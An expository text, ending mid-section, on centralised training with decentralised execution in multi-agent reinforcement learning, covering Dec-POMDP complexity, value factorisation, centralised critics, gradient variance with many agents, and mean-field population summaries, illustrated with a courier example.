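# Centralised training with decentralised execution for very many agents, and when a mean-field summary can stand in for the others

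## Many agents, one training phase and separate execution

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision makers can learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Possible settings include road traffic, electricity grids, robot swarms and financial markets. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, observe that applications increasingly involve hundreds or thousands of agents. A common approach is to train all the agents together, usually in a simulator where the full situation is visible, and then let each one act alone on what it can observe. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution, or CTDE.

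The training stage can track every agent when there are only a few, but no computer can tabulate the combined behaviour of thousands. Many methods therefore replace the individual agents with a summary, such as the share of agents in each state or their average action. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the problem, sometimes on small details of it.

The vocabulary comes from the single-agent case. An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and its *environment* is everything outside it that affects the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent takes an *action*, the environment returns an *observation*, and the agent updates its memory and acts again. The *state* is the true condition of the environment at a given moment, which an observation may reveal fully, partly or hardly at all. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an action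 was in a given state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may assign probabilities to actions instead of picking a single one.

A *value function* gives the total reward expected from a given situation onward under a particular policy. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts. For long or endless tasks, the total usually includes a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, making the value the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 10.

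Suppose N couriers each choose one of two depots, A or B, at the start of the morning, without seeing what the others choose. The team does best when they split evenly between the depots. Each courier is an agent, its choice of depot is its action, and the reward depends on all N actions.

### The cooperative problem with partial views

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines a Dec-POMDP as a set of agents, a set of states with a starting distribution, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, the probability of each next state given the state and everyone's actions, the probability of each combination of observations, a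 single reward function for the whole team, and a horizon or discount factor.

At every step all the agents act at once. The environment moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward. Since the state is hidden, an agent usually needs to remember what it has done and seen so far. Its policy πᵢ therefore maps its own history hᵢ to an action or to probabilities over actions. (Policies that react only to the latest observation are popular because there are far fewer of them, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse.) The *joint policy* is the collection of all the agents' policies, taken as one rule from what they all observe to what they all do. Its probabilities multiply:

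π(a₁, …, a_N | h₁, …, h_N) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × π_N(a_N | h_N)

This product form restricts the joint policies available to the agents. Two couriers with no information in common cannot use a shared coin toss to choose opposite depots. If each tosses its own coin, they go to different depots only half the time. They always go to different depots if the joint policy sends courier 1 to A and courier 2 to B. A Dec-POMDP always has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so the agents never need randomness to get the best result, though they may need different rules.

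### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Finding the best joint policy is hard even when every probability in the model is known. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory they require grows with the length of their description. For a single decision maker who sees the full state, finite-horizon planning is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. If the decision maker sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents that observe separately, it is NEXP-complete, as Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, work that goes back to the early 2000s. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions may take exponential time to write down and check. P and NEXP provably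 differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time.

The proof relies on a puzzle about tiling a large square board, with rules about which types of tile may be adjacent. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals the position of one to each of two agents, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the squares coincide and the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles break the rules, or if the corner square gets the wrong tile. The agents can be sure of losing no points only if their policies encode the same legal tiling of the entire board. A small decision problem can therefore contain a very large puzzle, since a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, over a million in all, needs only 40 steps to reveal both positions.

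Amato gives a cruder intuition by counting policies. An agent with two actions and two possible observations can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories within three steps, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Within five steps it has 31 histories and about 2.1 billion policies, and two of these agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

A central controller that saw both agents' observations would have more policies to choose from than the separate pair, about 4.4 trillion against 16,384 at three steps. Its problem is still in the easier class, so the number of policies alone does not explain the ranking. The controller can work out the best action for the joint history that occurred and ignore the rest. Separate agents cannot do this, because the right tile for one agent depends on what the other would have named at every square it might have been shown.

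Extra information helps only if it reaches an agent that can act on it. Bernstein and colleagues add a third agent that observes the entire state but has only one action and influences nothing. Together the three agents know the state exactly, but the problem is still NEXP-complete. These are worst-case results. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes whose complexity lies between NEXP and P, including problems where each agent's transitions and observations are independent of the others'. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms for some goal-directed tasks. Communication between the agents did not change the worst-case complexity in any class they considered.

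This difficulty already arises with two or three agents. A large N adds a second difficulty, which affects even a fully informed team. "Polynomial time" for a Markov decision process means polynomial in the size of its tables, and those tables need an entry for every combination of actions. If each of N agents has k actions, there are kᴺ combinations. With 100 couriers choosing between two depots, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, for every state. Population summaries are meant to address the second difficulty, but they do not by themselves give a courier the information it cannot observe.

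### Training together, acting apart

Amato sorts the methods by what information is available during training and what is available afterwards.

| Arrangement | Training may use | Each agent's action depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | Everyone's histories and actions, and the team reward | Everyone's histories, through one controller |
| Independent learning (decentralised training and execution) | That agent's own history and actions, and the team reward | Its own history |
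| CTDE | Everyone's histories and actions, the team reward, and often the hidden state | Its own history |

Full central control can give the best results because every action can depend on everything any agent has observed. But it needs fast, free and reliable communication for as long as the system runs, and a controller that can handle joint observations and joint actions, whose possible numbers multiply with each added agent.

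Independent learning needs none of that. It works with any single-agent algorithm, and it is the only choice when there is neither a simulator nor a separate training phase. Its weakness is that each agent treats the others as part of the environment, even though they are learning too. Suppose most couriers initially prefer depot A. It gets crowded, each of them learns that B is better, and they may all move to B together. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process if the other agents' policies are fixed, but not if they are changing.

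Independent learners can also fail to coordinate even when learning settles down. Sending courier 1 to A and courier 2 to B may be just as good as the reverse. Each courier may then correctly conclude that A and B are worth the same to it, and both may pick A. A central planner can avoid this by treating the team as one decision maker with joint actions and selecting one of the two assignments. Garrido-Merchán notes that for independent learners, the same reduction gets the optimal value right but loses the information about which optimal joint action each agent should follow.

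CTDE settles such questions during training, before the agents act separately. Training can select one good joint policy and give each agent its own part of it. In many methods, training also fits a *critic*, a learned estimate of future reward that uses joint information. The critic helps improve the policies and isn't used at execution. If every agent observes the full state, separate execution is trivial because each agent can look up its own component of the solved joint policy. Under partial observation, the hard part is learning from information that the finished policies can't use.

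The idea is much older than the name. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) identified the team as an especially simple kind of organisation to analyse, and Roy Radner developed the mathematics over the following years. As the economists Pratt and Zeckhauser describe their theory, a central authority assesses what information the members are likely to receive and specifies what each should do for each thing it might learn. Each member then acts on its own information. Dec-POMDP research adopted this division of labour, and Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents".

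Planning requires a known model. *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2013) moves from planning to learning, and proposes that agents could train with help they will not have during execution, as actors rehearse with prompters, breaks and feedback. In its test problem, two robots must turn to face each other and both must know that they have done so. A robot detects its partner's infrared signal only if the two are aligned and just one of them is emitting. In a laboratory, an overhead camera can supply each robot with the true headings and the partner's last action. In the field, a third robot would have to follow the pair with a camera, which is a harder coordination problem than the original.

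Their algorithm first uses the camera's information to learn the value of actions in each true state. It then learns how likely each hidden state and partner action is, given a robot's own history, and uses those probabilities to average the values. The result is a value for each action that depends only on the robot's own history. The journal version, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Decentralized Planning* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2016), added a convergence result under certain conditions and reported near-optimal performance on many benchmark problems, often with faster learning than methods without rehearsal. It also reported that the algorithm's way of representing policies scaled less well than that of a rival approximate solver.

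CTDE is popular but has no agreed definition. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, remarked that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever formally defined it, and the remark remains in his text of September 2026. He uses the term broadly, for any method that relies on information or coordination during learning that will be absent at execution. This includes *parameter sharing*, where one network serves as the policy of every agent. The boundary with independent learning is unclear, and Amato mentions that methods whose agents coordinate only on a set of random seeds could be classed either way. Knowing that a method "uses CTDE" therefore tells us little about how much joint information its training needs, which is what matters when N is large. Carmona and Laurière make the related complaint that CTDE often leaves the scaling problem unsolved,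 because the training algorithms still depend on joint actions and the global state.

### From a team to a crowd

In the courier example, suppose each courier chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin. A courier at A counts as 1 and a courier at B as 0, so each courier's number has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. If the tosses are independent, the fraction of the N couriers at A has variance 0.25/N, and so standard deviation 0.5/√N.

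| Couriers | Standard deviation of the fraction at A | The same in couriers | Chance of an exactly even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | about 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 | about 0.8% |

With 100 couriers, the fraction at A falls between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time; with 10,000, between 0.49 and 0.51. The fraction that actually occurs is part of the *empirical distribution*, the share of the N agents in each state or taking each action, and it is random. The *mean field* is the distribution that it approaches as N grows without limit, here half at A and half at B. A planner who replaces the random fraction by 0.5 makes a smaller and smaller error in the fraction, but a growing one in the number of couriers, and an exactly even split becomes rarer. Whether the replacement is harmless depends on which of these quantities the reward responds to. (How fast the error shrinks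 in general, over many steps, takes more work to establish.)

The replacement also relies on the couriers being *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two of them changes neither the probabilities of what happens nor the rewards. Then only the number of couriers at A matters. For 100 couriers, that number has 101 possible values, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of individual locations.

The mean-field method comes from statistical physics, where it describes large systems of identical particles with symmetric interactions. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions brought it into game theory in the mid-2000s, as did Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines independently.

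### One shared reward or many separate ones

So far the couriers have been a team. In *mean field control*, the limit problem for teams, one planner chooses a policy for the whole population to maximise shared reward, accounting for the policy's effect on the population. In a *mean field game*, the limit problem for self-interested agents, a typical agent takes the population's behaviour over time as given and responds as well as it can. The game is solved when all agents respond this way and the population behaves as they assumed. CTDE fits the cooperative case most naturally, but researchers also apply it to competitive and mixed cases.

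The answers can differ a lot. Suppose a courier who goes to B always waits one hour, while the wait at A, in hours, equals the fraction of couriers who go there. If x is that fraction, the average wait is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 0.5, where it is 45 minutes. But with 100 couriers split evenly, a courier who switches from B to A waits 0.51 hours instead of one. That courier saves 0.49 hours, while the fifty already at A each wait 0.01 hours longer, a total of 0.50 hours. Self-interested couriers keep switching until nearly everyone is at A and everyone waits about an hour.

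*Exploitability* is the most that one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. At the even split it is 0.49 hours, although the team cannot do better. With everyone at A it is zero, but the average wait is a third longer than at the even split. A training method proven to drive exploitability to zero can therefore still serve a team badly, and self-interested agents may abandon a policy proven to be near-optimal for the team. If all the agents receive the same reward, the team optimum is an equilibrium, since no agent can raise the shared reward above its optimum. But an equilibrium may still fall short of the team optimum, because improving the reward may require several agents to change their policies together.

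## How centralised training represents the joint policy and its value

The joint policy is a product of local policies, so it takes far fewer numbers to specify than a general rule for the team. Suppose 100 couriers each choose among five depots. Given everyone's history, the joint policy consists of 100 lists of five probabilities, or 400 free numbers, because each list must add up to 1. A central controller that could favour any combination of choices would need a probability for each of the 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

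The couriers pay for this saving in coordination, since only something that they agreed on beforehand or that they all observe can link their choices. Let z be a shared signal, such as the date or a list of random numbers loaded before departure. The probability of a joint action is then

P(a | h) = Σ_z P(z) × π₁(a₁ | h₁, z) × … × π_N(a_N | h_N, z)

When agents share a signal, their joint policy averaged over that signal is an average of products of individual policies, and need not be a product itself. For example, two couriers who both know the date can go to opposite depots and swap every day. A purely random signal can't raise the team's best expected reward, though, because the best joint policy needs no randomness.

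The product form also makes learning harder. Suppose two couriers each choose depot A or B, and earn 1 if they choose different depots and 0 otherwise. If they choose A with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). At p = q = 0.5, its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q = 0, and likewise for q. A learner that follows the exact slope therefore stays at that point until a random change moves it away.

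Most methods restrict each agent's policy to local information from the start and use the central information in the value function. Amato reports that few methods instead train a central controller and split it up afterwards, because the controller's choice for one agent may depend on what another agent observed, and no local rule can reproduce that.

### The value of a joint action

The usual object is Q(h, a), the total reward to expect if the agents take joint action a after joint history h and then follow their policies. *Q-learning*, a standard method for a single agent, improves an estimate of Q by comparing it with a target built from the observed reward r and the next history h′:

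y = r + γ max Q(h′, a′), with loss (y − Q(h, a))²

The maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. For the 100 couriers, a table of Q would need an entry for each of the 5¹⁰⁰ combinations at every joint history. A neural network can replace the table by taking the 100 choices as inputs and outputting one number, but the maximum still ranges over every combination.

*Value factorisation* builds the joint value Q from per-agent functions, so that each agent can maximise its own. *Centralised-critic* methods keep an explicit policy for each agent and use the joint value only to evaluate actions the agents have taken, so they never search for the best joint action.

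### Value factorisation

In value decomposition networks (VDN), which started the current line of work in 2017, each agent has a network that takes its latest observation, updates a memory of its history, and outputs a number Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each action. Training treats the sum of these numbers as the joint value:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

The loss is the same squared difference as in Q-learning. Since the largest value of the sum is the sum of the agents' largest values, computing the target for 100 couriers requires checking 500 numbers. After training, each agent keeps its own network and takes the action with the highest output. Amato points out that training fits only the sum, so a single Qᵢ does not forecast reward.

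Separate choices work only if each agent's best local action is its part of the best joint action. The literature calls this condition Individual-Global-Max, or IGM:

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Q_N(h_N, a_N))

VDN always satisfies IGM with respect to its own estimate of Q, but that estimate can be badly wrong. This happens in the Climb Game, a one-step test that *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses for a related purpose. Both agents receive the reward shown.

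| | Agent 1 plays u₁ | Agent 1 plays u₂ | Agent 1 plays u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays u₁ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays u₂ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays u₃ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the agents try all nine action combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum assigns a value of about −9.2 to (u₁, u₁), which is worth 11, and about 8.8 to (u₃, u₃), which is worth 5. Both agents then choose u₃.

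QMIX replaces the sum with a *mixing network* that takes each agent's Qᵢ and outputs the joint value. Its weights can't be negative, so raising any Qᵢ never lowers the joint value, and IGM still holds. A second network generates the weights from the true state, which lets the mixture change with the situation. The loss is again the squared difference between the joint value and a target, which QMIX computes at the actions the agents would choose separately. After training, the agents act without the mixing network.

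A monotone mixture still requires each agent's ranking of its actions to stay the same whatever the others do at that moment. The couriers' rankings change: B is better for courier 2 if courier 1 goes to A, and A is better if courier 1 goes to B. If all four combinations are equally common, the best fit for VDN is 0.5 everywhere, which favours no joint action. The best monotone fit is 1 for one of the two splits and 1/3 for the other three combinations. This undervalues the second split, which is also worth 1, but still sends the couriers to different depots. A factorisation can therefore misjudge many values and still select a good joint action. Weighted QMIX uses this by giving promising joint actions more weight in the loss. Some set of weights always recovers the best policy, but the algorithm has to approximate it.

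QPLEX goes further by splitting each agent's numbers into the value of its best action, Vᵢ, and a shortfall Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Vᵢ, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. Leaving out some rescaling by the state, the joint value is

Q = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ λᵢ(s, a) Aᵢ

The weights λᵢ must be positive, but they may depend on the whole joint action. In the courier example, suppose courier 1's top action is A and courier 2's is B. Large weights can push the values of the two crowded outcomes down to 0, while tiny weights leave the reverse split just below 1, so QPLEX can match the true values arbitrarily closely. It can represent every value function that satisfies IGM. Amato adds that common implementations compute the weights from the state instead of the joint history, and so lose this generality under partial observation. He still ranks QPLEX among the best-performing CTDE methods.

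The computation needed to choose actions now grows only in proportion to N, but assigning credit is still hard. In VDN, the derivative of the loss is the same with respect to every Qᵢ, so if the reward is 1 higher than expected, training pushes up Qᵢ equally for all 100 couriers, whichever of them caused the difference. Their contributions can be separated only after they have tried many different combinations of actions.

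### Centralised critics

A centralised-critic method gives each agent an *actor*, a network that stores its policy, and trains one critic on joint information. After each joint action, the critic moves its estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of what the agents did next. Each actor then changes its parameters in the direction

E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

which makes actions followed by high joint value more probable. This is the *policy gradient*. Training estimates the expectation E by averaging over samples. The critic evaluates the current separate policies, and has nothing to say about what a central controller could achieve.

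MADDPG (2017) handles continuous actions such as steering angles. Its critic takes every agent's observations and actions as input and outputs one value. Each actor outputs a definite action, and training uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change in that action would affect the critic's value. The original version has a separate critic for each agent, so it also works when agents compete.

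COMA addresses credit. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) introduced a baseline that averages over one agent's possible actions while holding the others' actions fixed. The learning signal for agent i is its *advantage* over that baseline:

Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(h, (a′, a₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over agent i's own actions a′, and a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of the other agents. The critic takes a₋ᵢ as input and outputs a value for each of agent i's actions, so the baseline needs five values for a courier choosing among five depots. Because the baseline doesn't depend on the action agent i took, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

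MAPPO extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. MAPPO's critic estimates V(h), the value of the joint history before anyone acts, so it doesn't need the joint action as input. The advantage is the same for every agent, approximately r + γV(h′) − V(h).

In the Climb Game, MAPPO and COMA can assign different advantages to the same joint action. Suppose both agents choose uniformly at random, and agent 1 plays u₃ while agent 2 plays u₂, for a reward of 6. The average reward over all nine outcomes is −3.4, so MAPPO gives both agents an advantage of 9.4. COMA gives agent 1 an advantage of 11.7, because its three actions average −5.7 against u₂, and gives agent 2 only 2.3, because its three actions average 3.7 against u₃.

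| Method | What training learns | What each agent keeps | What grows with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | Per-agent numbers whose sum is the joint value | Its own value network | The number of agents that share one error signal |
| QMIX | Per-agent numbers and a monotone mixture | Its own value network | The same, and the mixing network's input |
| QPLEX | Per-agent numbers and positive weights | Its own value network | The same, with the joint action as a further input |
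| MADDPG | Q from all observations and actions | A deterministic policy | The critic's input |
| COMA | Q, and a baseline for each agent | A stochastic policy | The critic's input, and the number of baselines |
| MAPPO | V from joint information | A stochastic policy | The critic's input, and noise in the shared advantage |

If the critic's input lists the agents one by one, its size grows only linearly with their number. If each courier's observation takes 20 numbers and its choice takes five, 100 couriers need 2,500 inputs and 1,000 couriers need 25,000. But the number of possible joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents, and training visits a vanishingly small share of them.

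### Noise from the other agents' exploration

Agents must try different actions to learn, and every agent's exploration affects the shared reward. Suppose each of 100 couriers chooses at random between an action that adds 1 to the team's reward and one that subtracts 1. One courier's choice makes a difference of 2, while the other 99 choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 10. To measure that difference with a standard error of 0.5, the courier needs about 1,600 trials. With 10,000 couriers, it needs about 160,000. Averaging the reward over the team instead of summing it doesn't help, because averaging shrinks the courier's effect and the noise by the same factor.

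Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, turned this intuition into a bound. They compare two ways of estimating agent i's gradient: one uses the joint value Q(h, a), and the other uses a local value that already averages over what the others might do. The variance of the first exceeds that of the second by at most

B² / (1 − γ²) × Σ_{j≠i} εⱼ² ≤ (N − 1) ε² B² / (1 − γ²)

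Here εⱼ is the most that agent j's choice can raise or lower the value relative to its own average, ε is the largest of these, and B bounds the size of ∇ log πᵢ. With B = ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows by about 5.3 with each additional agent, reaching 521 for 100 agents and about 5,260 for 1,000. For COMA, Kuba and colleagues prove a bound of ε²B²/(1 − γ²), which is 5.3 for these values and does not depend on the number of agents. In the ±1 example, COMA's baseline exactly cancels the contributions of the other 99 couriers.

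The remaining noise comes from the agent's own exploration, and COMA's baseline doesn't minimise its variance. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline that does, which gives more weight to actions that would produce large gradients. In a small example, an agent chooses among actions worth 2, 1 and 100 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and gives a variance of 1,015, while the optimal one is 43.7 and gives 673. The new baseline also improved COMA and multi-agent PPO on benchmarks based on the video game StarCraft II and on simulated robots.

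These are upper bounds, so the actual noise in a given problem may be lower. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the noise in a one-step congestion game where they could calculate the exact gradient. The variance of the standard estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents, somewhat faster than in proportion to N. They also claim that the learning signals in COMA and in factorised methods still become noisier as N grows. This is compatible with the bound for COMA because the bound assumes an exact critic, whereas a real critic has to learn each agent's small effect from the same noisy rewards.

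### What joint information adds to the critic

*Decentralised critics* are trained one per agent, each on that agent's own history and actions. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues proved that they give the same policy gradient in expectation as a centralised critic, and that the gradient has at least as much variance with the centralised critic. Until then, researchers had commonly assumed that a centralised critic improves cooperation and stabilises training. Both results hold because a fully trained decentralised critic equals the centralised one averaged over the other agents' histories and actions. The proof assumes that the critics have already converged, that histories have bounded length and that all agents have the same form of policy.

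The Climb Game illustrates the first result. A centralised critic quickly learns that (u₁, u₁) is worth 11, but it gives agent 1 that value for u₁ only when agent 2 also plays u₁, and gives −30 or 0 otherwise. If agent 2 chooses at random, u₁ earns agent 1 −6.3 on average and u₃ earns 3.7, so agent 1 moves towards u₃, as it would with a decentralised critic. In 50 runs per method, agents trained with either kind of critic ended at the outcome worth 5, while a fully central controller always found the one worth 11. This problem is known as a *shadowed equilibrium*.

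A breakfast game shows how a centralised critic's values can vary for the same action. One agent chooses the food and its partner chooses the drink. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and other combinations earn nothing. If the partner picks milk or vodka with equal probability, a decentralised critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a centralised critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the drink, a variance of 2.25. Differences in what the partner has observed add further variance.

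In most of Lyu and colleagues' larger tests, centralised and decentralised critics performed about equally. The exceptions mostly favoured decentralised critics. In one puzzle, two agents must open the door that hides a treasure and not a tiger, and they can listen for noisy clues first. Agents with decentralised critics did better, while those with a centralised critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door at once. In a pursuit task, the centralised critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, and don't conclude that decentralised critics are always better. A decentralised critic has to average over partners whose behaviour keeps changing, so its estimates can lag behind.

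Later work turned to which joint information the critic should receive. The 2021 comparison used critics based on histories, whereas many implementations give the critic only the true state. Amato summarises results from 2022 and 2023 showing that such state-only critics can be arbitrarily wrong under partial observation. The tiger puzzle has only two states, so a critic based on the state alone assigns no value to listening, although listening is the way to win. A critic that takes both the state and the joint history avoids this bias and often performs best, but Amato warns that too much joint information can still overwhelm a critic when there are many agents.

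### One network for every agent

Parameter sharing, in which all agents use one policy network, is the usual first step for large N because the number of networks does not grow with N. With 1,000 agents, each simulation step gives the shared network 1,000 training examples, whereas a separate network for each agent would learn only from that agent's experience. The examples are not independent, because the same team reward enters all of them. At execution, each agent runs a copy of the network on its own history.

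*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off between shared and separate networks in Q-learning. A shared network uses data more efficiently but doesn't specialise in each agent's role. Separate networks specialise better, but they require more resources in proportion to the number of agents, N, and usually take longer to converge. In the paper's implementation, the shared network has enough outputs for the largest action set. Agents with fewer available actions use the same network, and an invalid choice becomes a default action.

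Agents that share a network can behave differently if their histories differ. Designers can also add each agent's index to the input, as *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does for versions of MAPPO, VDN and QMIX. Without an index, two couriers with identical observations must choose between two depots with the same probabilities, so they can't reliably go to different ones.

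Sharing is also easy to set up. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the software library RLlib supports it directly by mapping several agents to one policy, but has no generic component for centralised critics or value factorisation. Users have to adapt those from particular algorithms. (Another library, EPyMARL, does let compatible algorithms reuse them.)

Independent PPO (IPPO) combines a shared actor with a shared critic that takes only local histories, so neither network's input grows with N. Amato reports that IPPO and MAPPO usually perform similarly on standard benchmarks. But IPPO learns from the team's reward, so the other agents' exploration still affects its learning signal. A centralised critic's input stays just as long when agents share networks, unless the designer replaces the list of agents with counts.

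### Larger teams in 2025 and 2026

CTDE remains the dominant approach to cooperative problems, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and recent work addresses its weaknesses separately. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases like the Climb Game, where agents can settle on a poor joint action. In its example, two agents earn 5, 10 or 20 if both choose A, B or C, and −20 if they choose differently. If each starts with a probability of 0.6 on A and 0.2 on each of the others, A earns −5 on average and C earns −12, so both agents drift towards A. Independent updates, the idea behind MAPPO, end at the outcome worth 5. Alternating updates, where one agent improves while the others stay fixed, also end there, because neither agent gains by switching from A on its own.

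ACPO, short for agent-chained policy optimisation, treats the simultaneous decision as a chain:

1. Agent 1 sets its action probabilities.
2. Agent 2's policy takes those probabilities as an input and sets its own, and so on down the chain.
3. Each agent's critic learns to predict the value at the next link. The last one learns from the reward and the value at the next step.

Agent 1's critic can therefore reflect that agent 2 would follow a shift towards C. If every agent observes the full state, they don't need to exchange messages, because each can compute the earlier agents' probabilities from copies of their policies. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the agents' separate updates add up to one step along the gradient of the joint policy. When the problem is small enough to represent in tables, their method converges to the best joint policy from any starting point. Under partial observation,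 each agent has to estimate the earlier agents' probabilities from its own history, and the practical version of the method also approximates the gradient.

The practical version beat MAPPO on all the simulated warehouse tasks, with up to 12 robots, and its lead grew with the number of robots. Without the chained critic, the advantage over MAPPO nearly disappeared. QMIX learned nothing useful in the warehouse, but it outperformed ACPO on two of five StarCraft maps. The main obstacle to larger teams is computation, since the agent in position i needs i − 1 network evaluations to reconstruct the earlier agents' choices. The whole team therefore needs 66 evaluations per step with 12 agents and 499,500 with 1,000.

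Yang and Liu try to reduce the noise instead. They add a signal from an engineering model that supplies a desirable state of the whole system, such as a balanced load across servers. They use the gap between the actual and desirable states to calculate how each agent's action should change. In the congestion game, the variance of this signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onward. They then compared their method with MAPPO and IPPO on a simulated cloud-scheduling task, where rewards closer to zero are better.

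| Agents | Yang and Liu's method | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −11.0 | −21.6 | −23.0 |
| 10 | −9.7 | −29.4 | −28.7 |

With two agents, MAPPO, IPPO and the new method performed about equally well. At the largest scales, MAPPO and IPPO failed to converge, even though they trained for 2.5 times as many episodes as the new method. The result shows that the noise can dominate with as few as ten agents, though this is not a general limit for MAPPO, which is a strong baseline on StarCraft maps with ten units a side. The new method trained 1,500 agents in about 35 minutes on a laptop. With 200 or more agents, it slightly outperformed a central scheduler that places each job using the state of all servers. However, the method needs a reference model that points in the right direction, and many problems have none.

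*Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2025) also reports runs with more than a thousand agents and memory use that grows linearly. But Sable is a single sequence model for the whole group and, according to *Oryx* (2025), carries a running memory from step to step during execution. Those runs are therefore weak evidence about agents that must act on separate observations. Yang and Liu left mean-field methods out of their comparison because those methods assume interchangeable agents, and the agents they tested differ.

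## The three replacements made when a population summary stands in for the agents

The phrase "mean-field approximation" can refer to three replacements, and a method can use one without the others. *Counting* replaces the list of named agents with the empirical distribution. *Taking the limit* replaces that random distribution with a fixed one. *Averaging* replaces a distribution with its mean or a few other numbers.

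| Replacement | Courier example | What makes it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The depots of 100 named couriers become the fraction at A | Exchangeable agents; exact for any N |
| Taking the limit | The random fraction at A becomes 0.5 | Weak coupling, nearly independent agents, continuity and large N |
| Averaging | The couriers' positions along a road become their mean position | Rewards and dynamics that depend on nothing else |

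Carmona and Laurière list three assumptions behind mean-field reinforcement learning: symmetry between the agents, weak coupling (no single agent has much influence on the others) and a limit theorem for large populations. Symmetry justifies counting, and the other two justify taking the limit. None of the three justifies averaging, because whether averaging is valid depends on the particular rewards and dynamics.

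### Counting

If two lists of couriers have the same number at each depot, one list is a reordering of the other. Any function that ignores the couriers' order therefore depends only on the counts. This holds for any number of couriers.

*The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) gives the example of 12 agents, eight of which take one action and four another. The 495 ways to assign those actions all give the same count of agents per action. In general, N agents choosing among k actions have C(N + k − 1, k − 1) possible counts, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With five depots, the saving is as follows:

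| Couriers | Joint actions | Possible counts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 244 million | 1,820 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁶⁹⁸ | 42 billion |

The number of counts grows roughly as N⁴ here, which is far slower than 5ᴺ, but a table for 1,000 couriers would still be too large.

Symmetry has to hold for the dynamics as well as the rewards. *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle, 2021) considers a central planner whose agents all follow the same transition rule and reward function, and affect one another only through the empirical distribution. The best value the planner can achieve is then exactly the same whether it sees every agent's state or only that distribution. Its decisions also become simpler. In one example, five individuals stand at nodes 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3 of a triangle. The planner can send one individual from node 1 to node 2 and the other to node 3 without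 choosing which goes where.

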